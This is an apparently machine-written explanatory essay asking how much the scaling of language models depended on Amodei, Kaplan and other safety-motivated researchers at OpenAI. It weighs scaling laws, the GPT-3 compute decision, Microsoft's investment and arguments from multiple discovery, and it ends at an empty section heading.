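# Credit and blame for AI scaling: multiple discovery and the role of individual researchers

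## Scaling, the researchers in question and the meaning of credit

Scaling means improving an AI model by increasing its parameters, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Progress in AI since 2018, including the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, has come largely from scaling. A small group at OpenAI, the company that built ChatGPT, did much of the early work on scaling language models, and several of them said that reducing risks from advanced AI was a main reason for their work. The best known are Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, a rival company.

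Admirers credit these researchers with seeing early where the field was going. Critics, many of whom share their worries about AI, blame them for speeding up the technology they feared. Both judgments assume that they made a large difference, which is open to doubt. The Chinese company Baidu had published related measurements in 2017, Google was building very large models, and many researchers already expected bigger models to perform better.

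### Parameters, data, compute and loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. During training, a computer runs the model on a large body of text, called the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to raise the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that actually came next.

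Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training a model takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) puts it at roughly six operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ operations.

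Loss measures a model's prediction error, and lower is better. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, averaged over a text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 4.0 means the correct token typically got a probability of about 1 in 55, and a loss of 2.4 means about 1 in 11.

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies another by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, where training text was plentiful, loss followed the formula L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, with N the number of parameters. Putting four values of N into the formula gives:

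| Parameters (N) | Loss (L) | log₁₀ N | log₁₀ L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 6 | 0.604 |
| 10 million | 3.37 | 7 | 0.528 |
| 100 million | 2.83 | 8 | 0.452 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 9 | 0.376 |

Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the loss by 0.84. The absolute gains shrink, from 0.65 to 0.54 to 0.45, so the curve flattens on ordinary axes. On logarithmic axes the same points form a straight line, because each step of 1 to the right brings a drop of 0.076. Someone who has trained the three smaller models can extend this line to predict the loss of the fourth before training it.

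A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. It forecasts loss much better than it forecasts abilities. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), Amodei said that loss can sometimes be predicted to several significant figures, but that it is very hard to predict when a model will learn arithmetic or programming. He also thought that nobody had a satisfying explanation of why scaling works.

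### Five parts of the scaling insight

People who argue about "the scaling insight" often have different achievements in mind. It helps to separate five, which may belong to different people: believing that scale improves performance; measuring how regular the improvement is; deriving a rule for allocating compute; paying for a very large training run; and publishing or selling the result so that others followed.

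The belief was common and easy to hold, at least in its mild form. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the Baidu study, called it "widely believed" that larger training sets and models should improve accuracy. The scaling hypothesis is the bolder belief that scaling known methods will keep producing broader and stronger abilities. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen described a strong version, in which researchers who have an architecture that scales can simply train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, up to general intelligence. An engineer could easily believe that more data and larger models would improve translation software, yet find the scaling hypothesis absurd.

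By his own account, Amodei worked at Baidu from 2014 on building the best possible speech recogniser. He saw consistent patterns as he added layers and data and trained for longer. He told Patel that he first thought these patterns were specific to speech, and generalised only after seeing them repeatedly in other tasks up to 2017.

Measuring the regularity is a separate task, and researchers were doing it by 1993, when Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at Bell Laboratories published *Learning Curves*. Working on networks that read handwritten digits, they modelled error as a power law in the size of the training set and used the resulting straight lines on logarithmic axes to save computing time. In one test they trained a new network on 12,000 examples to find out whether three weeks of training on all 60,000 would be worth it. They predicted from the lines that the fully trained network would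 have less than half the error of the older one, and the full run confirmed this. The work did not require any view about general intelligence. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) set out to predict error from model size and data size together, a few months before the OpenAI paper appeared.

A rule for allocating compute divides a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that with ten times the compute, the model should be about five times larger and the data only about doubled. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that model and data should grow equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla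 outperformed GPT-3 and also DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used the same compute budget. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter; GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two. The OpenAI group thus deserves credit for a rule that needed correcting fairly soon, but the correction did not overturn its more basic finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale.

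Somebody also has to pay for the training run. Gwern estimated that training GPT-3 cost around $5 million, which was trivial for a government programme but startlingly high for machine learning at the time. He thought Google and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people for such a run but lacked the conviction. He was judging from outside in 2020 and may have been unfair to what went on inside those companies. But his account suggests that funding depends on belief, another of the five parts. The mild belief justifies a somewhat larger model next year, but justifying a model a hundred times larger now takes something closer to the bold belief.

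The last part is letting others know. Gwern recalled in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the GPT-3 paper came out on 28 May 2020 to "no fanfare and much scoffing". Opinion shifted once people could try the model. A laboratory could in principle do everything else on the list and keep quiet, which would affect its competitors much less. Amodei and his co-founders came to treat publication as a decision with its own consequences. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) included a general policy of not publishing work that makes models more capable, so as not to speed up progress. The company also held back the first version of Claude, which it had trained in the spring of 2022.

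### The people

The argument often names Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Paul Christiano, who all worked at or with OpenAI while it scaled up its language models. "Safety-motivated researchers" is a fair label for them as long as it describes their stated motives and implies nothing about the effect of their work.

Amodei worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI in 2016. Kaplan worked with OpenAI while he was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University. According to a note in the 2020 paper, Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, Brown helped to build the software that trained the models, and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". Christiano is not one of its ten authors, who thank him only for comments. He is on the list because of his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's outputs and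 the model is then trained towards the ones they prefer. Christiano was the first author of a 2017 paper on RLHF, and Amodei and Brown were among his co-authors.

Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown then left to found Anthropic in 2021 with Amodei's sister Daniela and others. Fortune (2023) reported that Amodei left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. Anthropic dates the scaling laws to 2019 and credits them to "several members of what was to become the founding Anthropic team". It says this team also led the effort to train GPT-3. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, the Amodeis described GPT-3, the scaling laws and the group's safety research as parts of a single track record.

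The evidence on motive is uneven, but it is good in Amodei's case. He helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while still at Google, before any of the scaling work on language models. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders, he called RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since smaller models were not clever enough for the method to work. Another co-founder added that the scaling work took place within the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI, which thought that forecasting AI trends would help get safety taken seriously.

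In the same conversation, when a colleague asked Kaplan why he worked on AI, he said he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. This was at least partly a joke. A little later he said that the group had also been excited about safety and had hoped that language models would give AI systems some grasp of human values.

One speaker in *Building Anthropic* remembers telling advisers in 2016 that he had a background in startups, was not great at maths and wanted to help with AI safety. This is very probably Brown, whom the Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) introduces as a self-taught engineer and former startup founder with a B-minus in linear algebra. The evidence that McCandlish was motivated by safety is mostly that he associated with people who were. The motive is therefore clearest in Christiano, who did none of the scaling measurements,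 and least clear in McCandlish, one of the two people who led them.

Most of this testimony also dates from years after the events and comes from the founders of a company whose reputation depends on its concern for safety. The papers from 2016 and 2017 are better evidence because they were written before anyone had a record to defend. They show that Amodei and Christiano cared about safety early on. But the claim that the group scaled language models because of safety rests mainly on the founders' word.

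Other people at OpenAI did work that was at least as necessary, though neither admirers nor critics usually count them in the group. Alec Radford built GPT-1, the first of the series, and helped with the software and text collections for the scaling-law paper. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 convinced him about language. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been telling colleagues since before the company opened that "the models, they just want to learn." Amodei says that remark persuaded him that the pattern he had seen in speech was general. Sutskever did turn publicly to safety work in 2023, well after GPT-3.

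### The question, and the order of events

Four terms from the study of scientific discovery make the dispute easier to state. A multiple is a discovery made independently by more than one person or group, while a singleton is made only once. Priority is the standing of having made or published a discovery first. Counterfactual delay is how much later something would have happened if a given person or group had not done it. A researcher who publishes a week before a rival has full priority but a counterfactual delay of only one week.

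We therefore need to ask, separately for each of the five parts, what would have been different, and when, without these people. The measurement could be a multiple while the decision to pay for a giant model was a singleton, or the other way round. The answer also depends on who is missing. Without Kaplan, McCandlish might have led the same project a little more slowly, whereas removing all five researchers at once would leave a very different OpenAI.

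| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Cortes and colleagues at Bell Laboratories extrapolate power-law learning curves |
| 2012 | The image-recognition network AlexNet, co-written by Sutskever, wins a major contest |
| 2014 | Amodei joins Baidu to work on speech recognition |
| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models |
| June 2017 | Christiano, Amodei, Brown and others publish their paper on human feedback |
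| December 2017 | Hestness and colleagues at Baidu publish power laws in four domains |
| June 2018 | OpenAI releases GPT-1 (117 million parameters) |
| October 2018 | Google releases BERT (340 million parameters) |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
| September 2019 | Rosenfeld and colleagues predict error from model size and data size |
| January 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish scaling laws for language models |
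| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper (175 billion parameters) |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens limited commercial access to GPT-3 |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic |
| March 2022 | DeepMind publishes the Chinchilla rule |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

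## The case that a few safety-motivated researchers drove scaling

People who credit Dario Amodei's group with scaling and people who blame it tell much the same story about OpenAI between 2018 and 2020. Few researchers then thought a language model was worth an enormous sum of money. An unusual number of those who did were worried about the risks of AI, and one of them, Amodei, came to direct much of the company's compute. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the outcome was good.

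This case rests mainly on the decisions to pay for a giant model and to show it to the public. It depends much less on the scaling laws, and would be just as strong if someone else had measured them first.

### The claim, with praise and with blame

*The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, is based on more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors. Kantrowitz writes that some people in Silicon Valley see Amodei as the visionary who pioneered GPT-3, which led to ChatGPT. According to Kantrowitz, OpenAI gave Amodei 50 to 60 per cent of its compute for the project. Jack Clark, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, told Kantrowitz that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work". Clark thought anyone who made that assumption was bound to worry about safety too.

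Amodei's own claim is more careful. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that he and the colleagues who became his co-founders were "among the first to recognize" what people now call scaling laws or the scaling hypothesis, which allows that others recognized it too. He treats the two terms as interchangeable, but scaling laws are a measurement and the scaling hypothesis is a belief, and they have different histories. He said the group had measured trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and had forecast that the trends would continue at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. The forecast is the most distinctive part of his claim. The Bell Laboratories team of 1993 had extrapolated over a factor of five in training examples, while Amodei describes extrapolating over a factor of at least ten thousand in cost.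 But he was recalling the forecast about five years later, when part of it had already come true.

The fullest statement of the case for blame is a 2025 essay by a critic inside the AI safety community. The critic argues that the researchers who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic had acted "in effect as moderate accelerationists" from the start. The critic counts Amodei, Kaplan, Brown, Christiano and Benjamin Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, among a small group whose technical work enabled OpenAI to release ChatGPT. On this view, they scaled GPT quickly and then started a company that competed on the abilities of its models, and each of these steps shortened the time to dangerous AI so much that nothing else they did could make up for it.

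Others in that community have tried to explain how a few people could have so much influence. Safety researchers did only a small share of the work that made AI more capable. But most machine-learning researchers did not take artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, seriously. Safety researchers made up a much larger share of those who did, and they were the ones sketching out what might come next. If chips and talent were plentiful but few people had conviction, those few could have had an influence far beyond their numbers. Gwern's view of Google in 2020 fits this explanation well.

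### From simulated backflips to GPT-2

Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, reconstructs the decisions in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). GPT-1 attracted hardly any attention when it came out in 2018, but it led OpenAI to give Alec Radford more compute. At the same time, Amodei's safety researchers were looking for a better use of human feedback. They had started with a toy problem, using people's judgements to teach a simulated agent to do backflips. They could not explain much about human values to such an agent, so they wanted a system that could use language.

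Amodei told Hao in 2019 that the team wanted a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values", and GPT-1 was too weak for that. His remark is better evidence of motive than most of what the founders have said since, because he made it before GPT-3 existed and before he had a company of his own to promote.

Radford and Amodei therefore worked together. Radford gathered a larger and more varied collection of text, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained increasingly large models, ending with GPT-2. In Hao's account, Radford started this line of research, and much of the push for larger models came from the safety team.

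The sources differ slightly on who led the language project. The essayist treats Radford as Dario Amodei's co-lead. In a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished in 2026, Keach Hagey writes that Radford led the project with Daniela Amodei, while Dario was the company's research director. Hagey credits Radford with laying the groundwork for the GPT series. In both accounts an Amodei helped lead the project, but so did Radford, whom the essayist lists among the leaders who made no public commitment to safety work.

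Hao writes that GPT-2 made many OpenAI researchers reconsider their doubts that training on language alone would lead very far. According to Bloomberg Law's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026), Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, testified that Elon Musk had earlier called a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and told its developers that children on the internet could do better. Musk, also a co-founder and the main funder at the time of the remark, was suing OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission when Brockman testified, so Brockman had a reason to make him look foolish. The testimony also suggests that Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever already thought more of language models than Musk did.

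Amodei came to see scaling language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI. The main alternatives looked less promising. OpenAI's robotics work, for example, was slow and expensive because the team kept having hardware trouble with a mechanical hand. But OpenAI had publicly warned that GPT-2 could be dangerous, and a larger model would presumably be more so. In Hao's account, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result. He reasoned that a large enough lead would give the company time to make the model safe before less careful competitors caught up. Altman, who by then ran the company, agreed.

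### Bill Gates and the Microsoft money

A lead of that size required a partner with a great deal of computing power, and in early 2019 OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft. Hao describes Bill Gates as the one holdout among the key executives. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 had not excited him, and he saw no use for its robotic hand. He wanted a model that could read books, understand scientific ideas and help with research. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged GPT-2, which could summarise a little and answer some questions. Hao writes that the demonstration swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment that July.

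Documents from Musk's lawsuit, more than 200 of which GeekWire reviewed, support the larger point about language models but complicate the part about Gates. In his deposition, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, recalled Gates "wanting us to just do our own", meaning build AI inside Microsoft. Nadella testified that he and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, eventually drove the decision because they judged OpenAI's work on transformers and the GPT models more promising than other approaches. His account is compatible with Hao's if the demonstration only softened Gates's opposition, which Hao reports is all some researchers had hoped for. But it would be too strong to say that one demonstration won Gates over and so secured the money.

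Nadella's testimony matters more to the case than the Gates anecdote because it means that GPT-2, which the safety team had helped enlarge, was one reason OpenAI could afford GPT-3.

Microsoft had other reasons to invest in OpenAI. Scott wrote to Nadella and Gates in June 2019 that he "got very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models. That month he and the chief financial officer asked the board to approve the investment. According to GeekWire's coverage of Scott's testimony in May 2026 and the confidential memo to the board, Scott had warned that Google's own infrastructure had put it ahead and that, without OpenAI, gaps in experience and talent would make a Microsoft programme slow and risky. He also wanted a demanding customer to help Microsoft learn what kind of data centres to build. Given these worries, Microsoft might have spent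 heavily on AI even without GPT-2, though perhaps on something other than language.

The exhibits are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support its claims. The trial also did not settle who deserved credit for GPT. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late.

### Ten thousand chips for one model

As part of the deal, Microsoft was to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand V100s, the most powerful chips Nvidia then made for training AI. Amodei proposed using all of them at once to train a single language model. Hao stresses how odd this sounded when people considered a model large if it had trained on a few dozen chips, and doctoral students at MIT and Stanford felt lucky to have ten.

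Many of Amodei's colleagues doubted that it would work. Others thought it might, but argued for a more gradual approach, which they considered more measured, scientific and predictable. Amodei would not give way. Hao adds that the leaders backed him for different reasons: Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling transformers, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted "the biggest swing possible". OpenAI made Amodei a vice president of research soon afterwards. Hagey quotes a November 2019 email from Altman to the board about the promotion, which suggests that the argument took place earlier that year. According to GeekWire, the new machine was ready within six months of the July deal, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

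The model sizes help explain the gradualists' objection. GPT-2 had about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1. Another step of that size would have produced a model with about 20 billion parameters, but Amodei's team went straight to 175 billion, about 117 times the size of GPT-2. However, the second step also took longer, fifteen months rather than eight, so the number of parameters grew at almost exactly the same monthly rate in both periods. Amodei's plan sustained that rate after it had become very expensive. Kantrowitz puts the cost of the GPT-3 project at tens of millions of dollars, well above Gwern's estimate of $5 million for the training run. A cautious laboratory would probably have built the 20-billion-parameter model first and studied it before asking for more money.

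This is the best evidence that an individual mattered. Competent people inside the company preferred a real alternative, and Amodei won the argument against them. According to Hao's book, he also turned a general liking for scale into a plan for a specific machine.

Amodei had less control over how GPT-3 was released. OpenAI opened commercial access to it in June 2020, although the argument for building it quickly had depended on holding it back. The essayist accepts that Amodei had not intended this and felt misled by Altman. Amodei had had a warning a year earlier, during OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz which reports that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, headed by OpenAI's promise to merge with or assist another project in certain circumstances instead of racing it. As the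 deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman says he does not remember Amodei confronting him about it.

By mid-2019 Amodei had reason to doubt that OpenAI's leaders would keep to conditions he considered essential, yet he still pressed for the largest possible model. Critics can fairly hold this against him, though it casts more doubt on his judgement of the people around him than on the sincerity of his motive.

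### Whether someone else would have done it anyway

Amodei's team expected that if they did not scale GPT, another company soon would. The essayist considers this the first of three excuses and answers it mainly with evidence from Hao. According to the essayist, Google had invented the transformer but refrained from training on copyrighted text, and its leaders did not fully commit to giant language models until ChatGPT frightened them.

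Hao argues more broadly that scaling took OpenAI in particular, with its billionaire founders, its unusual ideology, and Altman's ambition, contacts and talent for raising money. A Chinese AI researcher told her in 2023 that OpenAI's project could only have happened in Silicon Valley, because no team in China, however talented, would have got $1 billion for a hugely expensive technology without a clear account of what it would look like and what it was for. Hao concluded that being in Silicon Valley was not enough, because other companies and investors there did not put unqualified sums into scaling until after ChatGPT.

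Hao's evidence concerns whether other companies fully committed to scaling, which is a demanding test. A company can build very large models for years without betting its future on them, and if a rival would have made that bet two years later, OpenAI's contribution was still a matter of timing. Hao shows that no other company did what OpenAI did at the time. Showing that no other company would have done it requires knowing how Google or Microsoft would have acted if OpenAI had never published GPT-3, and the behaviour of companies that were watching OpenAI is only weak evidence of that.

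The essayist also argues that without the rapid scaling to GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested, and that without Microsoft's money and discounted computing, OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3. The essayist thinks OpenAI could plausibly have collapsed, since it was a non-profit that was spending heavily on researchers' salaries and had several unprofitable lines of research. Nadella's testimony supports the claim about Microsoft's investment. The case that OpenAI might have collapsed is much weaker, since its leaders had been raising money before GPT-2 and Altman was evidently good at it.

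The essayist estimates from this that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by "at least a few years", but calls this a guess and gives no calculation. The estimate is for the whole company. The essayist then attributes most of OpenAI's effect to a handful of its employees, on the grounds that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles along the way. That step needs a separate argument, which Hao's explanation does not provide. If scaling needed Altman's fundraising and a billionaire's backing, then the hardest person for OpenAI to replace may have been Altman, who does not belong to the group.

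The two other excuses the essayist attacks concern whether the speed was worth it. One is that a safety-minded team had to get ahead first to make the models safe. The essayist replies that the safety work amounted to fairly superficial fine-tuning, which customers and regulators would have forced on any company, and that each published paper or demonstration showed competitors where to go. The essayist particularly criticizes the scaling-law paper, because people who want slower progress have little reason to advertise a reliable way to speed it up.

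The last excuse is hardware overhang, the idea that if AI research waits while chips improve, someone can later scale up very suddenly. Christiano has written that in hindsight the effect seems to have been real, and he guessed that avoiding it did more good than all the extra direct safety work that slower progress would have allowed. The essayist objects that buying more chips leads Nvidia to make more, so the overhang partly returns, and that a reckless company could use the same argument. Christiano's defence also supports the critics on the question of influence, because early scaling can only have reduced the overhang if it happened earlier than it otherwise would have. Anyone who defends the group this way can't also claim that scaling would have arrived at the same time without it.

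The essayist says the piece is "not a balanced analysis". It presents the case against Anthropic because the company's staff already make the case for it, and it invites people with inside knowledge to correct mistakes. It also assumes that nobody can keep AGI under control for long, which many safety researchers reject. The verdict depends heavily on this assumption, which implies that no safety research could have justified any acceleration, but the claim about influence depends on it very little. One reader who defended safety work at the leading laboratories, and thought the early release of GPT-3 may well have been a good thing, still accepted that Anthropic's leaders had made advanced AI arrive significantly sooner.

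### Who else at OpenAI wanted scale

The essayist also admits writing as if Amodei and others from the safety community developed GPT by themselves, which is not true. Sutskever officially directed the scaling of transformer models at OpenAI, and other managers joined in. This is the most serious problem for the case, because the safety group's share of credit or blame depends on what OpenAI would have done without the group.

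OpenAI was seeking large amounts of compute before it built its first GPT model. In a published reply to Musk, OpenAI (2024) said it had realised in early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of compute. It wrote that account long afterwards, as a party to a lawsuit, but emails in the court record support it. In June 2017, a year before GPT-1, Musk telephoned Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips for work on Dota 2, and Altman followed with a formal pitch that August. A Microsoft executive told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead. The idea of giving one project 10,000 machines was therefore at least two years old when Amodei proposed it. His important contribution was to apply it to a language model.

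In his talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that OpenAI's leadership was generally "on board" with the scaling hypothesis, while many other people inside and outside the company were not. He has not claimed that he had to convince his superiors. Hao likewise reports that Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed the GPT-3 plan.

Brockman tried to join the language project. Hagey reports that Dario Amodei did not want him involved at all, and that when Altman lobbied on Brockman's behalf, Daniela Amodei offered to step down as head of the project rather than accept him. Dario later told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman gave in. The Amodeis thus had considerable power over who worked on GPT. But this also makes Brockman's absence poor evidence that the project depended on them, because without them Brockman,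 a prolific programmer who believed in scale, would probably have taken a larger part in it.

Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research, which means he did not already run all of it. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* (2025), a lawyer asked Sutskever about a memo in which he had criticised Altman for not taking a firm position when Amodei sought that role and wanted Brockman fired. Sutskever answered that his overall sense was that Amodei's conditions were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright. He admitted that he did not know precisely what the conditions were, and he was hardly a neutral judge of them, since the memo listed him with Brockman on the other side of the quarrel.

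That quarrel was partly about credit from early on. Hagey reports that Amodei told people Altman underplayed Amodei's role, and that Altman promised him, in a November 2019 email, the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Most of the witnesses now work for, or hold shares in, one of two competing companies. Each side benefits from an account in which its own people were the first to see what was coming, so the points they agree on deserve extra weight. They agree that Radford started the GPT line, that Amodei led the work on GPT-3, and that OpenAI's leaders wanted to scale.

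On that evidence, the group's influence was probably greatest before the decision about the ten thousand chips. By late 2019 the company had Microsoft's money, a machine on order and several leaders who wanted to do something very large with it. Without Amodei, they might have built a 20-billion-parameter model first, or divided the machine between language, games and robots. In 2018 there was much less support for a larger language model. GPT-1 had made little impression, and many colleagues thought language was a dead end. The safety team, which had an unusual need for a model it could talk to, supplied people and a reason to make Radford's model 13 times larger. Hao does not report that anyone else at OpenAI was pressing for a larger language model then, though Sutskever may well have been.

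## The case that scaling would have come without them

Even if nobody else at OpenAI wanted a bigger language model in 2018, another company might have built one a little later. People who doubt that Amodei's group mattered much start from this possibility. Some think scaling would have arrived at nearly the same time whoever was involved. Others think it would have started years later, then grown faster and ended up in much the same place with less thought given to safety.

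### More than enough causes

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would have been enough on its own. Scaling was arguably overdetermined because the parts were public, chips kept getting cheaper, and several rich companies had reasons to try it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most sweeping version of this case in *The future of AI is already written*. The three, who founded the startup Mechanize to automate work, compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put up. They cite examples such as the aluminium smelting process that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered independently in 1886, and the sociologist Robert Merton's claim that such independent discoveries are the normal pattern in science. Their only evidence on language models is a comparison of two dates.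 They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model of GPT-4's level first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Two years is a short gap, but OpenAI was trying hard to close it. The gap would have been just as short if a few people with unusual conviction had been waiting for the chips. The comparison would be much better evidence if a laboratory with no connection to OpenAI had trained a similar model at about the same time.

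Barnett and colleagues are also more concerned with where technology ends up than with when it gets there. They accept that barriers cause delay. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it, but they reply that one generation is too short to judge a technology whose rewards come so slowly. They expect faster adoption where the advantage is quick and large, as with AI. Still, a five-year delay would hardly weaken their thesis, but it would matter a great deal to anyone assigning credit or blame.

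One critic of their essay responded with the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and did not report it. Petrov's case shows that one person can matter enormously, but nobody could have made his decision again the next day. If one laboratory decides not to train a large model, another still can. The same critic's example of movable type is closer to AI. Chinese printers had it centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect in China because the script has thousands of characters. The technique had a large effect only where conditions suited it, which is roughly what people who call scaling overdetermined would expect.

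A participant in a forum discussion applied a milder version of this view to two earlier figures: the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that AI could wipe out humanity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*. The participant guessed that without them, or any direct replacement, the world of 2025 would look much like ours, with different people and companies leading and progress perhaps a year behind. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in philosophy classes, Deep Blue's chess victory had been a major cultural event, and Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were projecting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky helped connect founders with funders, but the participant saw this as "a kind of catalyst role" that slightly sped up a process already under way.

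The comparison applies only roughly to Amodei. If Yudkowsky had never written anything, other people would have had almost twenty years to take his place, but if Amodei had left OpenAI in the middle of 2018, a replacement would have had about a year before the Microsoft deal.

Cheaper hardware is the main reason to expect that somebody would have tried scaling eventually. In another forum thread, a participant who used to run fringe AI experiments for fun pointed out that demand from video games would have kept improving graphics chips regardless of AI. As computation gets cheaper, more people can afford to try a large model, until one of them gets an impressive result and convinces investors. Suppose the price of computation halves every two and a half years. A training run that costs $5 million, Gwern's estimate for GPT-3, would cost about $1.25 million after five years and about $300,000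 after ten. Only a believer with a large budget can pay $5 million, but a university department could find $300,000. Falling prices therefore make it very likely that someone would have scaled up by 2030, but they do much less to explain why anyone did so in 2020.

### Christiano's argument about human feedback

While defending his own work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) argued more specifically that people should generally expect that "incidental capabilities progress from safety research is a small part of total progress". His reasons were that safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, that they are not trying to speed it up, and that additional people working at the same time contribute less and less. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

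Christiano had RLHF in mind. Critics said that his work on it had made language models more useful and profitable, and so had hastened dangerous AI. He replied that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that as RLHF became more important, it became "increasingly overdetermined" that somebody would have done it.

A few weeks later he put rough numbers on the argument. He did so in the comments on Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a reply to his post from a company that works on AI safety. Two of the terms in his model give the safety researchers' share of progress:

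- A is the proportion of AI researchers who work on existential safety. He guessed 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the definition.
- B is how much they speed up AI by accident, compared with what they would achieve by working on it directly. He guessed 10 per cent.

Multiplying the two gives between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the field's progress.

Neither number fits GPT-3. Amodei's team was making the model larger on purpose, so B was about 1. The relevant A is the team's share of the people trying to build giant language models in 2019, which was probably far above 10 per cent. If it was 30 per cent, the team accounts for 30 per cent of that work, which is not a small part. Christiano said he was setting aside safety researchers who work directly on making AI more capable.

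The argument therefore covers scaling only if Google, Microsoft or somebody else would soon have done the same thing. Christiano has been open about this gap. In the comments on his post, he told one critic that the big argument for a negative impact came from "safety-motivated folk being involved in training language models", not from RLHF. Another commenter, defending the post, argued that timing matters. They wrote that dismissing RLHF because others would have got there anyway is like calling the scaling of language models neutral for the same reason, when the main effect of most science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. The same commenter also gave some support to the view that the parts came from elsewhere, writing that ordinary language researchers at Google introduced the transformer and that Alec Radford's work on pre-training had nothing to do with safety.

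In a footnote he added later, Christiano made a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI, including early language-model training, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. That estimate covers one person who did none of the scaling measurements, so multiplying it by five would not give the group's effect.

The critic had estimated that the release of ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano objected that the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of transformers could each have had an effect that large, and that together they would explain far more variation than there was. He then corrected himself in the critic's favour, because the variances of independent causes add up, and variance is the square of the typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion,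 a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each account for all of the variation, because 100 × 10² = 100². So Amodei's choices could have had a large effect on AI without being more important than dozens of other people's.

Christiano said the underlying disagreement is that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while his critic tends to see events as more contingent and random. He also expects faster scaling later to make up part of any delay (the overhang argument).

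### A later start and a faster finish

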